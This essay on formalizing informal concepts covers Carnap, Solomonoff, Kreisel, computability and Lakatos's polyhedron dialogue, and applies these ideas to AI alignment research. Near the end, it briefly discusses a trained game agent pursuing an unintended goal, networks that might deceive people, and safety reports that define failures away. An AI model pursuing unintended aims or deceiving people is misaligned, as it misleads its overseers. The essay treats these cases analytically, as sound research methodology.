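The logician W. E. Johnson had already stated Carnap's symmetry requirement in 1924, in a book that Carnap read, made notes on and then forgot. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, studied the same condition under the name exchangeability. He proved that anyone whose probabilities for an endless series are symmetric reasons as if each item had the same unknown chance of being, say, blue. The measures in Carnap's continuum differ only in how they spread probability over the possible chances. Adopting symmetry therefore means assuming that the order of the data carries no information. Putnam's proof led to formal learning theory, which studies which methods eventually reach the truth on which kinds of problem.

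Another line of work began with Ray Solomonoff, who studied physics from 1946 to 1950 at the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the two exchanged views on induction. In 1964 Solomonoff published a theory of how to extend a long sequence of symbols. He stated the problem in Carnap's terms, as finding the degree of confirmation of the hypothesis that a given symbol comes next, and he shared Carnap's view that one can predict without formulating laws. He added the idea of a universal computer, which can run any program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used his theory to define intelligence.

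Solomonoff's probability for a sequence is the chance that such a computer's output begins with that sequence when the computer is fed random bits from coin tosses. The chance of tossing a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and for a 20-bit program it is about one in a million, so sequences that a short program can print have higher probabilities. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. The predictions converge on the correct symbols for every computable sequence, including the alternating one that defeats c*.

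Putnam's argument implies that the predictor can't be computable. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and there is no general way to tell which, so we can never finish adding up the chances. But we can get better and better lower bounds on the probability of a sequence by running more programs for longer. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, studied the class of functions that can be approximated from below in this way, which includes Solomonoff's. This class seemed to offer a way around Putnam's argument, because it has a member that predicts almost as well as any other.

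Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the diagonal argument returns at the next step. A prediction is one probability divided by another, and if we have only lower bounds on both, we have no bound on the ratio. He proves that no better procedure exists. Suppose we could compute rising lower bounds on the predictions:

1. Write 1s until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because writing 1s forever would be a computable pattern.
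2. Write a 0, then go back to step 1.

The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a probability above 1/2 to the wrong symbol infinitely often. That contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence, so no such lower bounds exist. We can only compute approximations that converge to the right value, and we never know how close they are. To make a prediction, we have to stop approximating at some point. If a computable rule determines that point, we are using a computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument applies to it.

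Solomonoff's theory also has its own version of Carnap's language problem. The probabilities depend on which universal computer we choose, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of computer and time limit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the usual answers to this problem and to the theory's uncomputability conflict. Defenders say that the choice of computer stops mattering in the long run, but this answer relies on the predictor that nobody can compute. If they recommend a computable approximation instead, two such approximations may disagree forever.

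*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) finds a similar limit for languages that include arithmetic, which scientific hypotheses usually need. No measure that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood can be defined in arithmetic, because its definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. If a measure only has to obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to every theorem of standard arithmetic, a computer can approach some such measures in the limit but can't compute any of them. Logical induction avoids this result because it doesn't require every theorem to have probability 1 from the start.

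### Was the formalization premature?

A formalization is premature if someone settles on a definition before knowing what it has to do, or before the stated conditions are strong enough to pick it out. Maher would reject this charge against Carnap. He considers most of the standard criticisms spurious and accepts only two: that laws get probability zero, and that Carnap's languages were too simple for most real science. Carnap himself treated c* as provisional, writing in 1950 that it might not be the best explicatum and that it would be enough for now if it improved on earlier methods.

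The charge is fair as a judgement on c*. Carnap's conditions allowed infinitely many measures, and he chose among them by simplicity, the requirement he ranked last. He conceded in the preface that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better, so he could not hope to single one out by its success. Goodman had published early versions of his objection in 1946 and 1947, before the book appeared. The rules also covered only qualitative descriptions and frequencies, not measurable quantities such as temperature or electric current, so they could not yet apply to the physics Carnap had used to motivate them. These warning signs were visible in 1950. The diagonal argument was harder to foresee, though Gödel and Turing had supplied the tools for it in the 1930s.

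The charge is much less fair to the programme as a whole. Until someone wrote down a measure, nobody could calculate what probability it gave a law, or find out that it could never detect simple alternation. These failures were precise enough for Hintikka and Solomonoff to build on. Carnap's mistake was to put most of his effort into the measures and too little into choosing the basic predicates. He left that choice largely to good sense, although the results depended on it. Bayesian statisticians have since built models for a wide range of realistic problems, and Maher counts these as explications of the same concept. But they choose a new model for each problem, using what they know about it, and don't expect logic to supply one.

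## The difficulty of matching a formal definition to an informal concept

Carnap could prove theorems about c*, but people could learn about evidence from them only if c* was close enough to what scientists mean by support. In 2017 the philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argued that every formalization has this difficulty. A formal definition has to be faithful to the informal concept, or it defines something else. It also has to reveal something that the informal concept alone does not, or there is little point in writing it down. The closer the match, the less room there seems to be for anything new. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this tension, between what Carnap called similarity and fruitfulness, the paradox of adequate formalization.

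The puzzle comes from the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford stated in 1942 in an essay on G. E. Moore. If "a brother is a male sibling" is a correct analysis, it seems to mean no more than "a brother is a brother". If it means more, then "brother" and "male sibling" differ in meaning and the analysis is incorrect. Carnap knew of this exchange, and his first discussion of explication appeared three years later. He avoided the paradox by not requiring the original concept and its replacement to be identical, which exposed him to Strawson's charge of changing the subject.

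### Definitions that cover too much or too little

A definition overgenerates if it applies to things the concept doesn't cover, and undergenerates if it leaves out things the concept does cover. Carnap's Piscis undergenerates relative to Fish, because it leaves out whales, which Fish includes.

First-order Peano arithmetic, a modern version of Peano's axioms, both overgenerates and undergenerates. It overgenerates because structures with extra numbers also satisfy it. We can show this by adding a new name, c, and an endless list of axioms that c is greater than 0, greater than 1, and so on. Any finite selection from the enlarged set of axioms is true of the ordinary numbers, as long as c names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem, some structure therefore satisfies all of the axioms, and in that structure c is greater than every ordinary number. Peano arithmetic also undergenerates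 because, as Gödel proved, some truths about the ordinary numbers don't follow from the axioms.

Adding axioms would fix only the second fault, because the argument about c would still work even if we took every first-order truth about the numbers as an axiom. But neither fault matters to someone who wants to prove that 3 + 2 = 5, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept that the axioms may be adequate for many purposes.

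Small losses can add up when one explication follows another. In Plato's Academy, people debated by question and answer, using analogies and examples as well as strict deductions. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from what the speaker has laid down, which excluded analogies. His formal system then covered only arguments with two premises, with every sentence in one of four forms, such as "All A is B". This excluded "Saturn has rings, so something has rings". Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might approve every step and still end up far from the original practice.

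### When a crude formula beats an expert

Dutilh Novaes and Reck looked to psychology for evidence that exactness can be worth such losses. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple statistical rules. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' grades from a 45-minute interview, school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The rule used only the school grades and one test, yet was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. According to Dutilh Novaes and Reck, the rules in later research did better in about 60 per cent of comparisons and equally well in the rest.

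Another example is the Goldberg rule, which classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, while experts are right in 55 to 67 per cent. The rule does better partly because it always gives the same answer for the same scores. Expert radiologists who examine the same chest X-ray on different days contradict themselves 20 per cent of the time, and a doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to diagnose it again in the next patient.

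Dutilh Novaes and Reck don't claim that these rules are explications. The studies show that a procedure can ignore most of what experts consider relevant and still answer their question better, so a formal definition isn't wrong just because it looks nothing like the way experts think. But in these studies researchers could check the answers against an independent standard. The counsellors' students eventually received their grades, and the rule didn't have to define a good grade. The Goldberg rule likewise assumed the distinction between neurosis and psychosis, and its accuracy was no evidence that the distinction was a good one. American psychiatrists largely dropped "neurosis" from their diagnostic manual in 1980. To test a formula for "goal" in this way, an alignment researcher would first have to name something observable that it should predict.

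### Accepting the mismatch

Dutilh Novaes and Reck respond to their own paradox by accepting the mismatch. An explication is meant to improve on the old concept, so its benefit comes from the differences, and fruitfulness matters more than similarity. They still require some similarity, because without it the new concept would not be a replacement for that particular old one. They leave open whether the two concepts should be similar in extension, meaning or purpose. Similarity of purpose seems to them the most promising option for a pragmatist and the least explored, though it is close to Brun's reading of Carnap.

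A referee suggested that they were describing an ordinary trade-off, and they replied that similarity is too important for that. The referee seems right. Piscis resembles Fish in covering salmon and differs from it in excluding whales, and a concept can do both without paradox. Sometimes there isn't even a trade-off. Tarski's definition agreed with the ordinary use of "true" throughout, and his work still led to the undefinability theorem. People can use a concept correctly without seeing what follows from it, so they can learn a great deal from a definition with exactly the right extension. The difficulty lies in showing that the extension is exactly right.

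### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel found a way to do this for logical validity and presented it at a 1965 conference in London that Carnap and Tarski attended. He thought philosophers gave up on informal concepts too soon. They find some unexpected ambiguities in a traditional concept and assume there will be no end to them, when in many cases a few distinctions are enough to get decisive results. In *On the methodology of informal rigour*, Dean and Kurokawa (2021) describe Kreisel as defending something close to old-fashioned conceptual analysis against methods such as Carnap's.

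Smith (2010) sets out the general form of the argument in *Squeezing arguments*. It starts with a precise condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept and another that is clearly necessary. Finding these is often easy but usually leaves many cases undecided. Any man over seven feet is tall and any tall man is over five feet, but most men are between those heights. Occasionally a mathematician can prove that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Then no cases are left in between, so the informal concept must have the same extension as both conditions.

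Smith's version of Kreisel's argument is about inferences in a first-order language, which contains words such as "not", "and" and "every". Informally, such an inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever the world contains and however we reinterpret the names and predicates.

1. If we can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard rules, the argument is valid. Each rule preserves truth under every reinterpretation, so a chain of them does too.
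2. If the argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. In other words, we can't reinterpret it as an argument about numbers with true premises and a false conclusion.
3. If it has no counterexample in the natural numbers, we can derive the conclusion from the premises. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Gödel first proved in 1929.

Take the argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires". If we let it be about numbers and read "admires" as "is less than", the premise is true, because every number is less than some other. The conclusion is false, because no number is greater than all numbers. The reverse argument has no counterexample, and a student can derive it in a few lines. Step 3 guarantees that every argument in the language is like one of these two. (If the language can also express identity, we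 have to allow counterexamples in finite collections of numbers, because of Etchemendy's sentence "there are at least two things".)

The result answers a doubt about the modern version of Tarski's definition, which considers only structures that are sets. The totality of all sets is too big to be a set, so an argument might be valid in every set but fail in that totality. Kreisel's argument rules this out for first-order logic, where it also gives Tarski's defenders the argument they needed against Etchemendy, that the definition selects the right cases. Kreisel's argument doesn't work for second-order logic, which also generalizes over properties. Step 3 fails there because no system of rules can derive all the valid second-order arguments.

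Philosophers disagree about which informal concept Kreisel captured. Hartry Field thought it was the intuitive concept of validity, but Smith doubts that there is only one. He asks whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, and whether everything follows from a contradiction, even unrelated conclusions. He thinks people's initial ideas don't settle such questions. Someone has to sharpen those ideas into the idea of validity in virtue of form before the squeezing argument can begin, and could reasonably sharpen them differently. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, also conclude that the method doesn't capture a unique informal notion of validity.

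Kreisel insisted that learning how validity relates to its formal counterparts did not mean that validity "was vague before". Dean and Kurokawa point out that he meant the notion of validity that mathematicians had relied on since the nineteenth century. His claim is more plausible for their notion than for most people's, since mathematicians already agreed on which proofs were good.

Only step 3 is mathematics. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 mailing list exchange, a contributor named Chow objected that someone must still affirm a link between the informal concept and the formal bounds. This is true, but it is much easier to judge whether each rule of inference is safe than to judge a whole definition of validity at once.

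### Computability: agreement and choice

In the 1930s several logicians, including Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, tried to define which functions on the natural numbers a person could compute by following rules. Turing's definition described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions looked very different, but they all turned out to cover the same functions. As Boker and Dershowitz (2022) state it, the Church–Turing thesis is that effective computations and Turing machines can attain the same results.

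Agreement like this between independent attempts is good evidence that they have found something, although they could still share a mistake. Smith thinks a squeezing argument can also be given for the thesis, but only for an idea that logicians had already sharpened, namely step-by-step calculation with no limit on time or paper.

Stewart Shapiro has argued since *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006) that this sharpening was partly a choice. He takes the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A word has open texture if a case could arise in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies (Shapiro 2025, *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*). For example, the woman who supplies the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who rears it can now be three different people, and the earlier use of "mother"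 doesn't determine which of them is the real mother. Such cases tend to arise unexpectedly, unlike the familiar borderline cases of a vague word.

Shapiro thinks that "computable" had open texture in the early 1930s. For example, it was unsettled whether a computable function had to be feasible to compute. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5, because there aren't enough particles in the universe. It is computable by all the standard definitions, but some mathematicians objected to calling functions like this computable.

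Another unsettled question was when to call a function computable if it has no value for some inputs. Let f(n) be the number of steps that program number n runs before it stops. If the program never stops, f(n) has no value. f is computable by the standard definition because we can run the program and count its steps, and the definition allows the count to go on forever when there is no value. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a real algorithm would also register when there is no value. f is not computable by their standard, since Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. Shapiro thinks the concept of computability people had in the 1930s didn't settle which standard was right.

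Logicians had a good reason to allow computable functions to have missing values. A computer can then list all the computable functions, and much of the theory of computability depends on lists of this kind. No computer could list exactly the computable functions that have a value for every input. If one could list them as f₁, f₂ and so on, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and have a value for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list. When missing values are allowed, g can be on the list, say as number k, because g has no value at k.

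None of this undermines the Church–Turing thesis. Once logicians had decided to ignore feasibility and consider functions with a value for every input, their definitions agreed, and this agreement was not a matter of choice. Shapiro and Smith therefore disagree less than they may seem to, since both think people had to make decisions before the concept had a definite extension. *Open Texture and Mathematics* (Shapiro and Roberts 2021) connects mathematics' resistance to open texture with the importance of rigorous proof, which is greater in mathematics than in almost any other subject.

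Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing analysed the concept of computability. A Turing machine handles symbols, so we have to specify which symbols stand for which numbers. If our notation put a star on the numeral for n whenever program number n eventually stops, a machine could "compute" which programs stop by looking for stars. To exclude this notation, we have to require that the notation itself be computable, which is circular. The objection is serious for an analysis, but an explicator can stipulate ordinary decimal notation. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, treats the formal definitions of computability as explications, though he adds a third step to Carnap's two.

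Soares's example of infinity also involved a choice. Cantor's method of pairing implies that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, so using it means giving up Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part. Shapiro cites 2009 work by Paolo Mancosu that shows how to keep Euclid's principle without contradiction, although the resulting theory is less elegant and needs some arbitrary-looking parameters. By twenty, Soares had therefore learned an excellent way to think about infinity, but not the only way to avoid talking nonsense about it.

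Shapiro concludes that conceptual analysis is the right method if a word has always expressed one definite concept, or a few definite ones that people conflated. Otherwise, the researcher has to say what the new concept is for and show that it serves that purpose.

### Formalizing too early in deconfusion

Shimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, has described two traps that people with his background can fall into when they formalize an idea. In one, which he calls obsessive formalization, a researcher tired of muddled discussion writes down an ad hoc definition, starts proving things about it, and is so relieved that he forgets to check whether it fits the original idea. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Shimi had done this in his own work on goal-directedness, and Shimi admitted it. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he hardly needed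 to consider applications, but later decided he was wrong.

The other trap is to judge a formal definition by the qualities mathematicians admire, such as sophistication, elegance and generality. In Shimi's experience, deconfusion mostly needs simple objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and an elegant model is worse if it loses a crucial detail. He adds that philosophers and social scientists may need the opposite advice, because they tend to build too few mathematical models.

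Wentworth's remedy is to work on one use of a concept at a time and apply what he learns to the next. He doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three uses, and he picks ones that seem as different as possible. This makes it harder to keep a definition that happens to suit one example. The method wouldn't have helped much with "computable", though, because no single definition suits both the uses where feasibility matters and those where it doesn't.

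A commenter on the forum disagreed with Shimi's emphasis, arguing that a fully clarified concept will "almost by definition" have a natural formalization in which people can recognise the original idea. On this view, someone who can't produce one should suspect that they are still confused. Even attempts that look premature are then worth making to check one's understanding, and Carnap's c* turned out to be such a check.

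Shimi agreed that a fully clarified concept can be formalized, but thought this was little help in judging which concepts are useful now. For example, alignment researchers get a lot of use out of "deception" without a formal definition. He thought that, of three well-known formal projects in the field (on power-seeking, abstraction, and the boundary between an agent and its environment), people considered only the one on abstraction to have fully clarified its concept.

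If the commenter's claim is true by definition, it can't be used to check whether a particular concept is clear. The commenter also borrowed a more practical test from Yudkowsky: whether you understand a property well enough to write a program that has it. But writing a program that has a property is different from writing one that recognises it. The idea of stopping is clear, and it is easy to write a program that stops, yet no program can recognise in every case whether another will stop. The test can also fail because developers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they could produce a network that deceives people without being able to say what deception is.

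## Lakatos on how proofs and counterexamples reshape concepts

Tarski and Turing each wrote down a definition and then proved theorems with it. In one case from geometry, mathematicians had a theorem and a proof long before they agreed on what the theorem was about. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) retold this history in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the first of four articles, as a conversation between a teacher and his pupils, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes. He thought that mathematicians often discover which concepts they need by trying to prove something and failing.

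### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron he checked, where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Cauchy found a proof in 1811. In the teacher's version, we imagine the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. The proof for a cube goes as follows.

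1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. This gives a small square inside a larger one, with four lines joining their corners. We have lost a face, so V − E + F is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Five diagonals give 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each time we lose either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total stays at 1 in both cases.
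4. A single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

Nothing here seems to depend on starting with a cube, and many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought that Cauchy had settled the matter for all polyhedra.

One pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away no edges or vertices, so step 3 is wrong. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the conjecture. The teacher repairs the step by removing triangles only from the outside, in an order that never splits the network. This repair doesn't require anyone to reconsider what a polyhedron is, but global counterexamples, which are solids for which the formula itself is false, do.

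| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube set on the top face of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

Simon Lhuilier described the hollow cube, the frame and the stacked cubes in 1812–13. He got the idea of the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, which included clear crystals with other crystals inside. The last solid in the table has twelve faces that pass through one another, each a five-pointed star. Johannes Kepler drew it in 1619, and Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that it doesn't fit the formula.

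### Five responses to a counterexample

The pupils disagree about what to do. One wants to surrender the conjecture, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. "Polyhedron" would then keep its broad meaning of any solid whose faces are polygons, but the class would give up a formula that works for a great many solids without learning why it works for them.

A pupil called Delta answers that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. He says that a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube has two. Someone then shows him two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form one surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. He forbids the edges of a face to cross, to exclude the star-faced solid, and adds a clause about cross-sections to exclude the picture frame. Each time he insists that this is what "polyhedron" had always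 meant. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. A sarcastic classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. Ludwig Schläfli had come close to this in 1852, when he argued that the star-faced solid was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula.

Exception-barring keeps the concept unchanged and restricts the theorem. A pupil called Beta first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and adds further exceptions as they turn up. Lhuilier had trusted a similar list, but twenty years later another mathematician noticed that it omitted the joined pyramids. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, in which a straight line between any two points stays within the solid. This is safer but excludes too much. A cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face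 is not convex, yet it still satisfies the formula (9 − 16 + 9 = 2). The restriction also doesn't explain anything, because Cauchy's proof never really uses convexity.

Another pupil, Rho, keeps both the theorem and the solid but recounts the solid's parts. He sees the star-faced solid as having 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. This move, monster-adjustment, changes what counts as a face or an edge. Rho's count is a valid description of the shape, but he prefers it only because it saves the formula. Poinsot made the same switch, writing in 1858 that the formula held for every polyhedron, including the starred ones he had used against it in 1809.

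The teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, is to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. We can't flatten the picture frame after removing a face, so the proof fails at that step. He calls a polyhedron simple if we can flatten it in this way, and restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra. This also excludes the hollow cube and the star-faced solid.

The stacked cubes are simple, but the triangulation fails on them. The top of the larger cube is a ring around the base of the smaller one. The first line we draw across the ring adds an edge without cutting the ring in two, so the total drops by one. That is why the solid's total is 3 and not 2. The teacher therefore also requires every face to be simply connected, meaning that any line across it from corner to corner cuts it in two. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with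 simply connected faces. It covers the dented cube, which Beta had excluded, and each condition is there because a step of the proof requires it.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A frame sawn from a single board isn't simple and has two ring-shaped faces, yet 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 because the two failures cancel out. The conditions can also be badly stated. A cylinder has three faces, two edges and no vertices, so its total is 1. Its faces have no corners, so they trivially meet the condition that every line from corner to corner cuts the face in two. One pupil protests that everybody had assumed such lines exist, although he had mocked Delta for the same kind of excuse.

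Lakatos's rule for such cases is to accept the counterexample, find the hidden assumption and state it as a condition. But the condition has to come from the proof. A pupil jokingly suggests requiring at least 17 edges. This would exclude the cylinder, but it would also exclude the cube, and no step of the proof involves the number 17.

### Concepts that come from proofs

A pupil called Pi points out that the teacher has widened the old concept as well as narrowed it. Cauchy's proof applies to a globe with the map of an imaginary world on it, if the countries and seas count as faces and the borders as edges, as long as no country or sea surrounds another. Nobody before Cauchy would have called this globe a polyhedron. The proof covers the globe but not the picture frame. Lakatos calls a concept defined by what a proof covers "proof-generated", and he thinks that it replaces the original one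 completely. Mathematicians who took up the subject after Cauchy gradually lost interest in solids with flat faces and studied stretchable surfaces.

His other main example comes from calculus. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if an endless series of continuous functions has a sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. (The graph of a continuous function has no jumps.) Consider this series for values of x from 0 to 1:

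x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …

The first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 for every x below 1, but at x = 1 it is always 1. Every term is continuous, yet the infinite sum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

Niels Henrik Abel knew of exceptions by 1826 and kept to power series, a familiar class of series where he expected no trouble. This was exception-barring, like Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof, which takes enough terms to get close to the sum and then uses the fact that finitely many continuous functions have a continuous sum. The number of terms needed can depend on x. To get within 0.1 of the sum in our example, we need 22 terms at x = 0.9, 230 at x = 0.99 and 2,302 at x = 0.999, and no number of terms is enough for every x below 1. The proof works only if, for any margin of error, there is a point in the series, the same for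 every x, after which the error stays within that margin. Mathematicians now call this uniform convergence, and with it as a condition Cauchy's theorem is true. Lakatos credits Seidel as the first to state the rule of turning a guilty assumption into a condition.

Mathematicians already had a fairly precise idea of convergence, but there was no everyday idea of uniform convergence for Seidel to clarify. They would have had little reason to divide convergence in two if the proof had not failed.

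### Concept stretching

Pi also defends Delta. The first people to study polyhedra were thinking of solids without tunnels or ring-shaped faces, and for those the conjecture was true and the proof was sound. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) likewise describes monster-barring as a way to deal with objects that nobody had in mind when the conjecture was made. In 1794, Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by planes. His definition covered more than he intended, and critics used it to bring in picture frames and hollow cubes. So Delta's critics had stretched the concept. Delta was trying to describe the old one, although he seemed to be changing it with each new clause.

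Lakatos still favours the critics, because someone who kept to the old concept would have had a true theorem but no reason to notice which steps of the proof mattered. But he concedes in a footnote that his account simplifies the history, since Kepler had counted star-faced solids as polyhedra more than a century before Euler.

Critics can refute any claim if they may stretch the meanings of its words without limit. In Lakatos's dialogue, a sceptical pupil argues that 2 and 2 sometimes make 5, since two articles weighing two pounds each weigh five pounds in total when they arrive in a one-pound box. Another pupil replies that some stretching is irrational and proposes to fix the meanings of the words that people need in order to argue at all, but the dialogue ends without listing those words.

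### Definition after proof

Lakatos attacked philosophers who, in his view, confused mathematics with formal systems, and he named Carnap as a clear example. He also objected to the idea that explication should be finished before scientific discussion begins. The word "tunnel", for example, was vague, because a solid whose tunnels branch may have no definite number of them. According to Lakatos, mathematicians tried to prove and refute a formula for solids with tunnels, and ended up counting how many cuts one can make in a surface before it falls apart. A follower of Carnap might have expected them to explicate "tunnel" instead.

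Carnap and Lakatos disagree less about the result. Pi refuses to call a whale a fish because, like Carnap, he thinks a theory should decide how to classify things. It is also hard to know whether an explicatum will be fruitful in Carnap's sense before trying to prove theorems with it. Lakatos adds an account of where a good explicatum can come from, which Carnap hardly discussed. But they differ about when to fix the definition. No one in 1811 could have written a test like Tarski's for "polyhedron", because mathematicians would have disagreed about whether a picture frame was one.

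In 1978 the logician Solomon Feferman objected that Lakatos had described only one of the ways mathematics grows and had undervalued what formal logic reveals about its structure. Some theorems don't fit Lakatos's pattern. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and later repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor. They proved exactly what Fermat had claimed, without having to revise the concept of a whole number. Lakatos's teacher allows for such cases when he says that proofs improve conjectures mainly in young, growing theories and often don't in mature ones. De Benedetto extends the range of examples somewhat by treating the polyhedron case, the invention of quaternions (a system of four-part numbers) and the early history of group theory as cases of selection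 among mathematical concepts.

Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg show in *Kneebone and Lakatos* that two forgotten articles by the British logician G. T. Kneebone, from 1955 and 1957, anticipated Lakatos's ideas about how mathematics develops. *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice* (2011) contrasts Frege's view that mathematical concepts are definite and fixed with the view in *Proofs and Refutations* that people can modify them.

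Tanswell's *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts* (2018) uses the second view to argue that mathematicians also practise conceptual engineering. Cappelen holds that there are no conceptual "safe spaces", where we could be sure that our concepts need no improvement. Tanswell argues that this is true even of mathematics, seemingly the best candidate for an exception, because mathematical concepts can have open texture, as Shapiro found with "computable". The polyhedron case supports him, since excellent mathematicians used the word for decades without agreeing on what it covered. An alignment researcher should therefore not assume that a concept needs no improvement because it appears in a theorem.

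### Builder and breaker

Alignment researcher Abram Demski recommended a similar exchange in his September 2022 post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, which GreaterWrong's *Deconfusion* lists alongside Shimi's essays. A builder makes a proposal, and a breaker looks for a case in which it fails. The builder then revises the proposal, and they repeat the process. One person can play both roles. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had used the same roles in a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

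The breaker has the same role as the pupils who invent strange solids, but it is harder to check whether a breaker has succeeded. Anyone can count the edges of a picture frame, even if they disagree about whether it is a polyhedron. A breaker in alignment often describes an AI system that nobody has built and argues that it would behave badly, so people can doubt whether such a system is possible. The builder's proposal may also be a plan without a proof, in which case a failure doesn't show which step is wrong.

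Demski considered the objection that worst-case reasoning is unsuitable for deconfusion, since people need to understand a subject before they can engineer anything robust. A reader of the post complained, relatedly, that these exchanges too often end with the conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, when the participants could have asked which training settings would make the feared failure happen. In Lakatos's terms, the participants surrender when they could have incorporated a lemma. The complaint is about how people play the builder-breaker game, and a builder can avoid the problem by writing out the argument for a proposal before the breaker starts.

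### Monster-barring in alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Suppose a researcher uses this definition to argue that a system with no such search inside it can't skilfully pursue an aim that its developers never intended:

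1. To pursue an aim in a new situation, a system has to choose actions that lead to it there.
2. It can find those actions only by searching through the possible ones and scoring them.
3. A system that does this is an optimizer.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. If someone examined the player and found only learned reactions, such as running right and jumping over things, with no search, the player would seem to be a counterexample.

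A monster-barrer would reply that only an optimizer really pursues an aim, so the player wasn't pursuing one. That makes the researcher's claim true by definition, but the player still misses the coin. Someone who insists that a search must be hidden in the network is adjusting the monster, unless they can find the search. To incorporate the lemma, the researcher has to admit that step 2 is false, because the new levels were so similar to the old ones that reactions learned in training still worked. She can then restrict her claim to situations where no such reaction would lead to the aim.

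Both the monster-barrer and the researcher end up with a claim that the player doesn't refute, but only the researcher has learned something about AI systems. Her restriction comes from a step in the argument, and it applies to systems she hasn't examined. It also leads to a falsifiable prediction that the player shouldn't be able to finish a level that requires a long, unfamiliar detour to the left. Because she still counts the player as a system that pursued the wrong aim, she can't call other systems safe just because they contain no search. With the monster-barrer's definition, a developer could remove every such failure from a safety report without changing the system.

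She may find that she only meant to talk about optimizers, as Delta only meant ordinary solids. She can fairly say so, as long as she also withdraws any reassurance she has given about systems that are not optimizers.

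## Experiments on intuitions about cases

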